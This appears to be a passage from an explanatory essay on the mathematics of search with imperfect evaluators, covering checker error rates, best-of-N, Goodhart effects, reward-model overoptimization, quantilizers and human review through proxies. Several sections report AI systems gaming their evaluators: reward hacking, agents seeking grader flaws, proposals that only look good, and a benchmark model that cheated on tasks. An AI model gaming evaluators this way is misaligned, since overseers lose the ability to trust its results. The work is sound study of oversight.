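| 50 | 99.5% | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |

After 20 draws, more computing can add at most four percentage points to accuracy. A better checker could add much more. Reducing e from 5% to 1% raises the limit from 67% to 91%, while accepting every correct answer raises it only to 69%. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a study of programming models, tried far weaker artificial checkers, which reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. At the same 10% rate of correct draws, the strictest could not raise accuracy above 31%.

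With only one draw, a checker that rejects any correct answers can only reduce accuracy, here from 10% to 9%. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that people had reviewed. An AI agent fixed 32.5% of the problems when it submitted its only attempt unchecked, and 25.1% when a language model had to approve the attempt first. The checker therefore rejected about 23% of the correct fixes. It became useful once the agent had other attempts to submit instead. Iyengar's planning method, calibrated on a small set of problems with known answers, used no checker for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

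### When problems differ in difficulty

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate over many problems can mislead. Suppose the average success rate is still 10%, but half the problems have a rate of 20% and the model can't solve the other half. With the same t and e, the limit on accuracy is 82% for the solvable problems and zero for the others, which averages to 41% instead of 67%. With enough draws, the searcher submits a wrong answer to every problem the model can't solve.

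Real problem sets vary in this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers an average MATH problem correctly 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would give 96% coverage, but Iyengar calculates 61% from the model's actual success rates, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. This variation also explains why coverage keeps rising over thousands of draws. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after N draws would be 1/(N + 1), or 9% after ten draws and 1% after 100. If every problem instead had a success rate of one half, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten draws.

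Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from combining them. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B failed independently on MATH, combining them would add about five percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 AI systems all failed the same 26 of the 500 problems.

These complications make a rising coverage curve a poor guide to accuracy. Iyengar extended coverage curves to predict accuracy as though the checker were perfect, and the predictions were off by 6 to 24 percentage points with real checkers. The formula did better where the checker made frequent mistakes, but by less than one point for real software tests. Extending the earlier accuracy curve worked better for a searcher who submits the highest-scoring answer.

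### Stronger models and fixed tests

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted answers that were wrong was higher for weak models, while Iyengar found that the share of wrong answers that were accepted, e, was higher for strong ones. These findings are compatible because the two shares have different denominators. On HumanEval, e rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

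Suppose that a weak model answers 10% of its attempts correctly and a strong one 90%. Suppose also that the tests accept every correct answer, and that e, the share of wrong answers they accept, is 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted answers are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong answers pass the tests about 20 times as often, but it produces far fewer of them. Because e can differ this much between generators, it has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

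If a checker gives scores, adjusting its pass mark for each model may be enough to stop it from accepting more wrong answers from a larger model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the smaller 8B version. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model. This adjustment isn't possible with ordinary software tests, which have no pass mark to change.

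### Asking a judge again

A searcher can ask a judge several times and take the majority verdict. This removes random mistakes but can reinforce mistakes that the judge makes consistently. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct, and the judge always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the rest. Among the wrong answers, 60% each have a 75% chance of being accepted on any call, and the others have a 5% chance, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. With very many calls, the majority verdict is to accept all the wrong answers in the 75% group and reject the others. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore falls from 56% with one call to 50%.

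Iyengar tested this with published verdicts from eight language models, picking a model at random for each call. The table compares a single call with the majority vote of nine calls on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Discrimination | 0.88 bits | 0.84 bits |

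A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so consulting more judges could not remove those errors, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls instead of one led to a quarter fewer wrong answers being accepted, and more correct ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four draws and by 4.8 with 64.

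*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria each make language-model judges better at choosing among long sequences of actions. The benefit from repetition agrees more with the GPQA result than with the MATH-500 result. Repetition is worth trying when a judge often changes its verdict on the same answer, but a searcher needs some answers already known to be right or wrong to tell whether the changes correct mistakes.

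### Dividing attempts among many problems

So far, each problem has had its own supply of attempts. Bae (2026) asks in *Give Up to Get More* how to divide a fixed supply among many problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability f, and the problem already has k attempts, another one helps only if all k fail and it succeeds. The probability of this is f(1 − f)^k, which is largest when f is 1/(k + 1). After 15 attempts, the sixteenth is most likely to help on a problem with a success rate of one in 16. It is about 24 times less likely to help on a problem with a rate of one in 1,000, and very unlikely to help on a problem with a rate of one half, which the searcher has probably solved already.

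The best way to divide attempts among problems therefore gives few or none to those that are nearly hopeless with the available budget. At least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed instead give the hardest problems the most attempts. The best rule that does this achieved at least half of the possible gain over an equal division on problem sets that a model mostly solves, but at most 13% of the possible gain on sets that it mostly fails, even when Bae supplied the true success rates.

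A checker lets the searcher stop working on a problem once an answer passes. The searcher then has to choose which unsolved problem to try next, and without information to tell the problems apart, trying them in turn is as good as any other method. With an average of 16 attempts per MATH problem, the weak model Pythia-1.4B solved 14% of the problems when they were tried in turn, and 27% when the search favoured problems that a related model had often solved. The gain came from knowing something about the problems, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest.

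False acceptances can remove almost all of this gain. Bae added random checking errors on four difficult problem sets with average success rates between 1% and 9%. The gain fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%. At that rate, the checker has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 16 attempts at a problem the model can't solve, and the searcher then stops working on that problem. Rejecting 20% of correct answers reduced the gain little or not at all.

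Bae concludes that the checker must accept wrong answers much less often than the model produces correct ones, and thinks software tests usually meet this condition. The HumanEval tests did not meet it, since they accepted about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, while only 13% of its answers to the hard tasks were correct.

### How far selection can move the answers

Submitting only the answers a checker accepts changes the distribution of what the user receives. If 10% of draws are correct and a perfect checker removes all the others, each correct answer becomes ten times as likely as before. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this change is limited. It requires the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the submitted answers, to be at most β. The paper calls this a coverage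 constraint, but "coverage" here does not mean the share of problems solved.

They measure the shortfall from the best accuracy that the limit allows. When β is small, raising it increases the shortfall, because the best allowed accuracy improves faster than an imperfect checker can follow. In an intermediate range, a good enough checker can reduce the shortfall. Beyond that, raising β makes no difference, and the shortfall stays at

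(1 − f) × [1 − f(t − e)/s]

With f = 0.1, t = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the shortfall is 33%, so the formula gives the same 67% limit as Iyengar's. Although the formula includes t − e, that difference alone is a poor guide to a checker's value. A checker with t = 0.85 and e = 0 has the same difference, but its shortfall is zero because everything it accepts is correct.

In experiments with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the shortfall followed the predicted curve. The larger model had a smaller final shortfall because more of its draws were correct. The smaller model needed about eight draws per submitted answer with an imperfect checker and six with a perfect one, because the imperfect checker accepted fewer answers overall.

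### Rarer plans and adaptive generators

Success rates in these experiments are far higher than those discussed in the dispute about AI-generated plans. Bae's difficult sets have average rates of 1% to 9%, or between 3 and 7 bits of rarity. Even 10,000 draws cannot reliably find an answer much rarer than one in 10,000, which is about 13 bits. No experiment here comes near one in 10 billion, or 33 bits. At that rarity, a checker with t = 0.9 and e = 0.05 would accept an answer after about 20 draws, but the chance that it is good would be one in 560 million.

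The measured error rates are also weak evidence about whether any checker could do better. On most CodeContests problems, Iyengar found that the tests available to the model accepted no wrong programs. But even if the tests rejected all of 10,000 wrong programs, that would show with 95% confidence only that e is below about one in 3,300. In the programming experiments, a program also usually counts as correct if it passes a larger set of tests, so a program whose faults both sets miss is counted as correct.

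Most of the experiments also use generators that don't learn from the checker. Brown and colleagues kept every attempt separate, and Iyengar's method can switch to another model after a rejection but doesn't change what either model proposes. For a given model and problem, f and e therefore stay fixed throughout the search. Training a generator on the checker's verdicts can raise f, but it can also raise e, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

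## What happens when the search exploits the evaluator's errors

An evaluator's false acceptance rate predicts how often it will accept bad plans only if the searcher draws plans at random and takes any that pass. Keeping the highest-scoring plan, or training the generator to earn higher scores, favors plans that score well for any reason, including the evaluator's mistakes, so the error rate measured on random plans understates the risk.

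*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives an example in which a safety filter correctly rejects 60 of every 100 plans. It accepts the other 40, of which 39 are safe and one is unsafe, so 2.5% of accepted plans are unsafe. A second evaluator then scores the accepted plans. Safe plans score 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while unsafe plans average only 0.2 but have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.6 is therefore four standard deviations above average for a safe plan but only 1.4 for an unsafe one. Above that score, unsafe plans outnumber safe ones by about 65 to 1.

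In their simulation, the filter's error rate stayed the same, but the highest-scoring accepted plan was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one draw and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 draws.

### Value plus error

In the simplest model of this effect, a plan's true value V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator's score is V plus an independent error, which is also normal, with mean 0 and variance s². A plan that scores x then has an expected value of

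E[V | score = x] = x/(1 + s²)

The score has a variance of 1 + s², where true value contributes 1 and the evaluator's error contributes s². If s = 1, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2.

Decision theorists call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. The evaluator is right on average over all plans, but the plan with the highest score probably leads partly because of an error in its favor, so its value tends to be lower than its score. The table shows the effect for best-of-N, a search that draws N plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Values and errors have equal variance (s = 1).

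| Plans drawn | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value | Average value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 billion | 9.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

In this model, a longer search still finds better plans. But because of the evaluator's errors, the value obtained is 29% lower than it would be with a perfect evaluator, however many plans the searcher draws.

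Dividing each score by 1 + s² corrects the searcher's expectations. It also changes which plan ranks first if some plans are harder to judge than others. A plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1. But the searcher has to know these variances, and a wide search will tend to pick plans whose error variance the searcher has underestimated.

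### Errors with heavier tails than values

Searching longer can make the result worse if very large errors are more common than very large values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the expected value of plans that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, and values have much lighter tails, the expected value falls back to the average for all plans. If errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

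The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that extreme selection gains nothing, though the chosen plans need not be harmful.

The next table compares two error distributions, each with variance 3. One is normal, and the other is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³.

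| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 10 occurs about once in 1,000 draws, while a value above 10 occurs less than once in 10^23. Nearly every plan that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error. But for scores up to 3, the heavy-tailed evaluator is the more informative of the two, so someone who tested both on ordinary plans could easily choose it, even though it fails in a long search.

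Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and a deliberate search for high-scoring texts found only modest gains. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it. Their reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of value, which they doubt is true in practice.

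### How far selection moves from the base distribution

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the search's output and the base distribution. For each plan, they divide the probability that the search returns it by the probability that a single base draw produces it, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the search's output.

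For best-of-N there is an exact formula. If a share u of base draws score below a given plan, best-of-N makes that plan N × u^(N − 1) times as likely as one draw does. Averaging the natural logarithm of this ratio gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Best-of-100 sampling is 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) from the base distribution, and best-of-10-billion is 22 nats (31.8 bits) from it.

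No such formula exists for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator in many small steps, each building on the last. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that the generator's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Style changes can add to the divergence even when they affect neither score nor quality. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing weaker and stronger selection by one method, but not for comparing different methods.

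### Reward models that stop helping

Gao and colleagues studied how strongly answers can be selected by a reward model's score before the score stops being a reliable guide to quality. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they selected answers by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

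The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early improvement and β the later decline, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 draws, the gain would be gone by about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

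In the value-plus-error model with normal errors, true value always rises with the score, so the model can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the proxy mainly fails on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. True value fell more slowly with larger proxies. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one.

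These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the set-up leaves out the mistakes people make when judging answers, but later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a generator directly on human preferences, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, strengthening selection by methods such as best-of-N either always helps, always hurts, or has a single turning point. A searcher who can measure true value on a sample of problems can therefore look for that point and stop there.

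How far away the turning point lies depends on how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true value is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons the evaluator learned from, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise this limit. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 300,000 comparisons support about 13 nats, or 19 bits. Supporting 33.2 bits would take about 5 billion comparisons. The model assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of any other, much as the no-free-lunch theorems do for plans, so an evaluator that generalizes well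 could need far fewer comparisons.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain does grow with the square root of log M, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

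When an imperfect filter screens answers for safety, choosing from more answers can make the result more or less safe, depending on the reward model that ranks them. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from a Qwen model to each of 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful content. One model filtered the answers for safety, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a third model judged whether the top-ranked answer was safe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of top-ranked answers judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the answers and the filter were the same.

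The difference came from how the reward models ranked safe and unsafe answers that had both passed the filter. With 256 draws, only 1.6% of cases had no safe answer available. An unsafe answer outscored an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. We therefore can't tell from the filter's error rate alone whether a longer search will be safer or less safe.

### Proposals that look good and proposals that are good

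Human reviewers can also reward plans that only look good. In another 2022 discussion, about having AI systems do alignment research, Wentworth asked readers to consider all possible ten-page documents. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and some of those would actually be good. Wentworth argued that each additional complicated requirement, such as actually being good, shrinks the set of documents exponentially. Documents that only look good would then vastly outnumber those that are also good, so a search for documents that reviewers approve would nearly always find one that only looks good.

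Another participant illustrated the argument with invented figures. Of the 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^200 look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 are correct. A generator that can identify only promising strings would need another 100 bits of information to find a correct one. The participant guessed that longer review would shrink the promising set, from 2^300 for a quick check during training to 2^200 after a month's study by an expert and 2^150 after five years. Even then, only one promising string in 2^50 would be correct.

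Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the counting argument would apply equally to human authors. It would imply that almost everything people write that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he thought was partly true. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier when the review is short. But if the review is long and well-informed critics look for holes, he thought doing good work soon becomes easier than faking it, depending on the kind of work. He also objected that the argument leaves out the reviewer's skill. Wentworth answered that human authors can examine their own reasoning and trust the process that produced a proposal. An AI's reasoning may be so unlike ours that presenting a convincing train of thought is easier for it than following one.

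Counting documents gives them all equal weight, which no real generator does. If a generator has learned from competent researchers, good proposals may make up a large share of its persuasive ones, so Christiano is right that counting doesn't settle the matter. But strong selection can eliminate a favourable starting share of good proposals, as it did in the example with 39 safe plans for every unsafe one. Long reviews protect against this only if they remove the largest errors. A review that reduces ordinary errors but still misses a few very persuasive bad proposals leaves the heavy tail of errors in place.

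The answer may also differ between fields. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains, including alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expresses optimism about evaluating experimental work, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. It expresses less confidence about conceptual work, where reviewers have little to rely on except their own thinking. This distinction is plausible, since an experiment can reveal an error in a persuasive argument that reviewers might otherwise accept.

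### Agents that aim for a high grade

A generator can produce high-scoring mistakes without trying to. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued against building an agent whose goal is to find the plan that a grader will rate highest. Such an agent, by contrast, has a reason to look for flaws in the grader, because a bad plan that the grader overrates serves its goal as well as a plan that works.

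They compare a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with one who cares only about his mother's opinion of how hard he works and how well he behaves. At first the two act alike. As the second child comes to understand his mother better, he finds ways to impress her that have nothing to do with work or behaviour, while the first has no reason to look for them.

Turner and Baker think the same problem would arise with a goal as simple as making diamonds, so they don't attribute it to the complexity of human values. Improving the grader as the agent improves doesn't reassure them, because a more capable agent also understands the grader better. They don't object to using grades in training to teach an agent to care about diamonds themselves. They also don't worry much about a person picking the best of three research projects, because so few options rarely include a disastrous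 error.

The argument is convincing for an agent that can search a very large space of plans and understands how its grader works. It is weaker when the agent can affect little beyond the task, or when the grader is a proof checker with few exploitable errors. It also doesn't show that training with grades produces an agent that cares about diamonds. Such training also rewards plans that fool the grader, so it could teach the agent to look for them.

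Benchmarks are also evaluators, and a model can exploit their errors. In June 2026 METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. When a search exploits the evaluator, measuring how good the search is requires a second, more reliable evaluator.

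### Limiting selection

One response is to leave the evaluator unchanged and select less strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. In the paper's model, the objective needs at least D/a bits. Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is how far the required safety level exceeds what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective.

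For a required level of 0.5, an arbitrary-objective level of 0.001 and a chance of one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the objective needs at least 4 million bits. It needs so many because most outcomes are out of reach in most environments, so it must identify safe alternatives for a vast number of situations. The basic result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues argue that allowing generalization between similar outcomes would not remove the difficulty, but they analyse only an extreme form of generalization.

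They also proved that an objective with very little information can improve on an uninformed choice if the agent optimizes it only weakly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a proxy with catastrophic results, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such a proxy.

Selection can also penalize unfamiliar plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the version with this penalty kept improving. However, the best answer is sometimes an unusual one, and the penalty is likely to lower the score of a plan that is good in a new way.

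Wachi and colleagues tested a method that limits how far selection can depart from random choice among accepted answers. The method reduced the rise in unsafe answers with Beaver. With Skywork, which tended to favour safe answers, 8.7% of the method's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which limit expected harm whatever the evaluator's errors are. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random draw. If one draw in a million is disastrous and q is 1/1,000, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000. Best-of-N has a similar bound, since N draws give any plan at most N times its original chance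 of selection.

The same limit applies to good plans. If a fraction f of draws are good, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most f/q, and if a fraction h are disastrous, its risk is at most h/q. To succeed reliably, it needs a q no larger than about f, which makes the bound on risk at least about h/f. The guarantee is useful only if disastrous plans are much rarer than good ones in the base distribution. If good plans have a rarity of 33 bits, q must be about one in 10 billion, and even a disaster rate of one in 10 billion then puts the bound at about 100%.

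A better generator helps more than a smaller q. In the earlier drug example, a generator that obeys known chemistry finds a good plan about once in 10,000 draws, so q can be one in 10,000. If one in a billion of its draws is disastrous, the risk of choosing a disastrous one is at most one in 100,000. But confirming that disaster rate by sampling would take about 3 billion judgements.

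## Whether slow human evaluation limits the search

Nobody can carry out a blind search for rare plans if judging each one takes ten hours. The sceptic in the 2022 discussion raised this objection using an example where one plan in 100 million is acceptable. Finding one would take a billion hours on average, which the sceptic rounded to 100,000 years. The case in dispute was a 33-bit search, with one good plan in 10 billion, which would take about 100 billion hours, or more than ten million years. Both figures assume that someone judges plans day and night, and a reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year would need over four times as long.

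Reviewing takes far less time if the reviewer can judge parts of a plan separately. For the earlier plan with 33 yes-or-no choices, spending ten hours on each choice would take 330 hours, or about eight working weeks.

The optimist replied that a person doesn't have to judge most of the plans. Engineers can train a neural network to imitate the person's judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce plans that the network scores highly. Such a network is a proxy evaluator, a fast but less reliable substitute for the human. The optimist thought that existing versions of this technique could easily supply 33 bits.

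The sceptic guessed that even rankings wouldn't yield 33 bits in any reasonable time if each judgement took ten hours. Whether that is right depends mostly on how reliable the judge is. With ideally chosen questions, the search takes 330 hours if every answer is right and about 620 hours if one in ten is wrong. It takes two working years if one in three is wrong, and more than five if four in ten are.

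If each answer takes ten hours and gives one bit, the optimist's estimate of 1,000 to 100,000 bits would take one reviewer 10,000 to a million hours, or five to 500 working years. A generator that has learned from existing medicine and engineering already supplies some of these bits, and a written comment can convey more than one bit. The optimist's position is therefore easiest to defend if most of the information comes from sources other than the human's verdicts.

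### Learning from human comparisons

The optimist had in mind the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It trains a generator and a proxy at the same time. The generator is a policy, a network that chooses a simulated robot's movements, and the proxy is a reward predictor, a network that scores them. Three processes run side by side:

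1. The policy controls the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
3. The software adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

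To fit the comparisons, the method needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

A difference of 1 in total reward gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training makes the person's actual answers as probable as possible under this rule. Since people sometimes choose wrongly even when the better clip is obvious, the method also treats one answer in ten as random.

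A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Each comparison had four possible replies and so carried at most 2 bits. The limit for all 900 was therefore 1,800 bits, many times more than 33. If each comparison had taken ten hours, all 900 would have taken four and a half working years.

The method was cheap because the judgements were quick. For video games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. If each comparison took ten hours at the same wage, the labour would cost $360,000, while the computing would still cost about $25.

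Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In the game of Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The predictor had learned from the behaviour of an untrained policy, so it captured only part of what people wanted from a better one. A slow human evaluator therefore has to keep labelling plans as the generator changes, and can't label one batch and leave the rest to the predictor.

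Later work reduced the number of comparisons and extended the idea to language models. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip learned from 300 comparisons, using a predictor that considers earlier movements and so can track how many times the robot has turned. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a proxy that needed no human verdicts on individual answers. A model wrote 100 answers to each training problem, software labelled them by comparing their final results with the known ones, and a second model learned to predict the labels. This second model was then used to choose among answers to new problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), adding a reward model's ratings to a majority vote reduced final-answer errors from 22.3% to 14.1%.

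Developers now use language models as judges, sometimes without training them on a particular person's verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites the slowness and cost of human annotation as reasons to use model judges. The uses it lists include comparing models, rewarding them in training and filtering their training data.

### How many plans reach the human

Suppose that the proxy judges every plan and the human reads only those it accepts. The number of plans the human reads for each good one is then one divided by the proxy's precision. With t and e as the proxy's true and false acceptance rates, this is

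1 + (1 − f)e/(ft)

The 1 is the good plan, and the rest are bad plans that the proxy accepted. The table assumes a rarity of 33 bits, a proxy that accepts every good plan, and a human who needs ten hours to evaluate each plan.

| Discrimination of the proxy | Bad plans it accepts | Plans the human reads | Working time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | all | 8.6 billion | 43 million years |
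| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 8.4 million | 42,000 years |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | about 8,200 | 41 years |
| 27 bits | 1 in 134 million | 65 | 16 weeks |
| 33 bits | 1 in 8.6 billion | 2 | half a week |

Each bit of discrimination from the proxy halves the number of bad plans a human reviewer reads, so the reviewer's speed limits only the bits that the proxy doesn't supply. A reviewer can read 200 plans in a working year, which supplies 7.6 bits and leaves about 25 for the proxy. Reading twice as fast would reduce the proxy's share by one bit.

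The human still has to be reliable, because a proxy with 27 bits of discrimination sends the human 64 bad plans for every good one. The human then needs 6 bits of discrimination for an accepted plan to have a 50% chance of being good, and 12.6 bits for a 99% chance.

Screening also takes computing time. The generator has to produce about 8.6 billion plans for each good one, and the proxy has to evaluate them all. At one second per plan, 1,000 processors would need about 100 days. At a rarity of 1,000 bits, no proxy is fast enough to screen the number of blind draws needed to find a good plan, so the generator has to improve during the search.

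Training the generator against the proxy avoids most of the draws, but it doesn't reduce the number of plans the human has to read. At best, the trained generator produces 64 bad plans for each good one, the same ratio as in the shortlist (the plans that the proxy accepts). If the generator learns to exploit the proxy's errors, the proportion of good plans is lower.

Building knowledge of the field into the generator reduces how much the human must read. In the drug example, a generator that proposes only plans consistent with known chemistry produces one good plan in 10,000. Without a proxy, the human would need 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, to find one. A proxy that accepts every good plan and one bad plan in 128 leaves the human 79 plans to read, which takes about 20 weeks. So 7 bits from the proxy are nearly as useful here as 27 bits were for blind draws. This makes the optimist's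 proposal much more plausible, because it needs only a modest proxy and a generator with existing knowledge of the field.

### Checking the proxy

A proxy has to reject about 400 million bad plans in a row before we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than one in 134 million (400 million is about three divided by that rate). If a person needed ten hours to label each plan, the test would take two million working years.

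Most of that labelling is unnecessary when good plans are so rare. Almost every random plan is bad, so the share of random plans that the proxy accepts is effectively an upper limit on e. Engineers can measure that share by running the proxy on 400 million random plans, without asking anyone whether the plans are good. But a proxy that rejects everything would also pass this test, so they also need to show that the proxy accepts good plans. This is harder because a random sample almost certainly contains none.

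Good plans from outside the search, such as treatments that doctors already know to be effective, can help test whether the proxy rejects good plans. If it accepts 30 of them in a row, we can be 95% confident that it accepts at least 90% of plans of that kind. It may still reject good plans that work in an unfamiliar way.

A more direct test is to have the human judge plans from the shortlist. If the claims about a 27-bit proxy are right, one shortlisted plan in 65 is good, and a person who judges 195 of them, which takes about one working year, has a 95% chance of finding at least one good plan. If none of the 195 is good, the claims are probably wrong, but the test doesn't show whether the proxy accepts too many bad plans, rejects too many good ones, or was given too few good ones. Someone has to repeat the test after the generator is trained further.

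Researchers often check real proxies on far fewer labels. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a language model as a potentially reliable checker of mathematical answers because it agreed with the benchmark's verdicts on 95.24% of 168 items. Even if a checker rejected 168 wrong answers in a row, that would be evidence of only about 6 bits of discrimination. Six bits can be enough for training on problems that a model often solves, but it is far fewer than 27 bits.

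The labels used to test an AI judge may come from another proxy for human judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 collections of code used to test the judge, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. If the calibrated model and the judge miss the same faults, they will agree, and the test won't reveal those faults.

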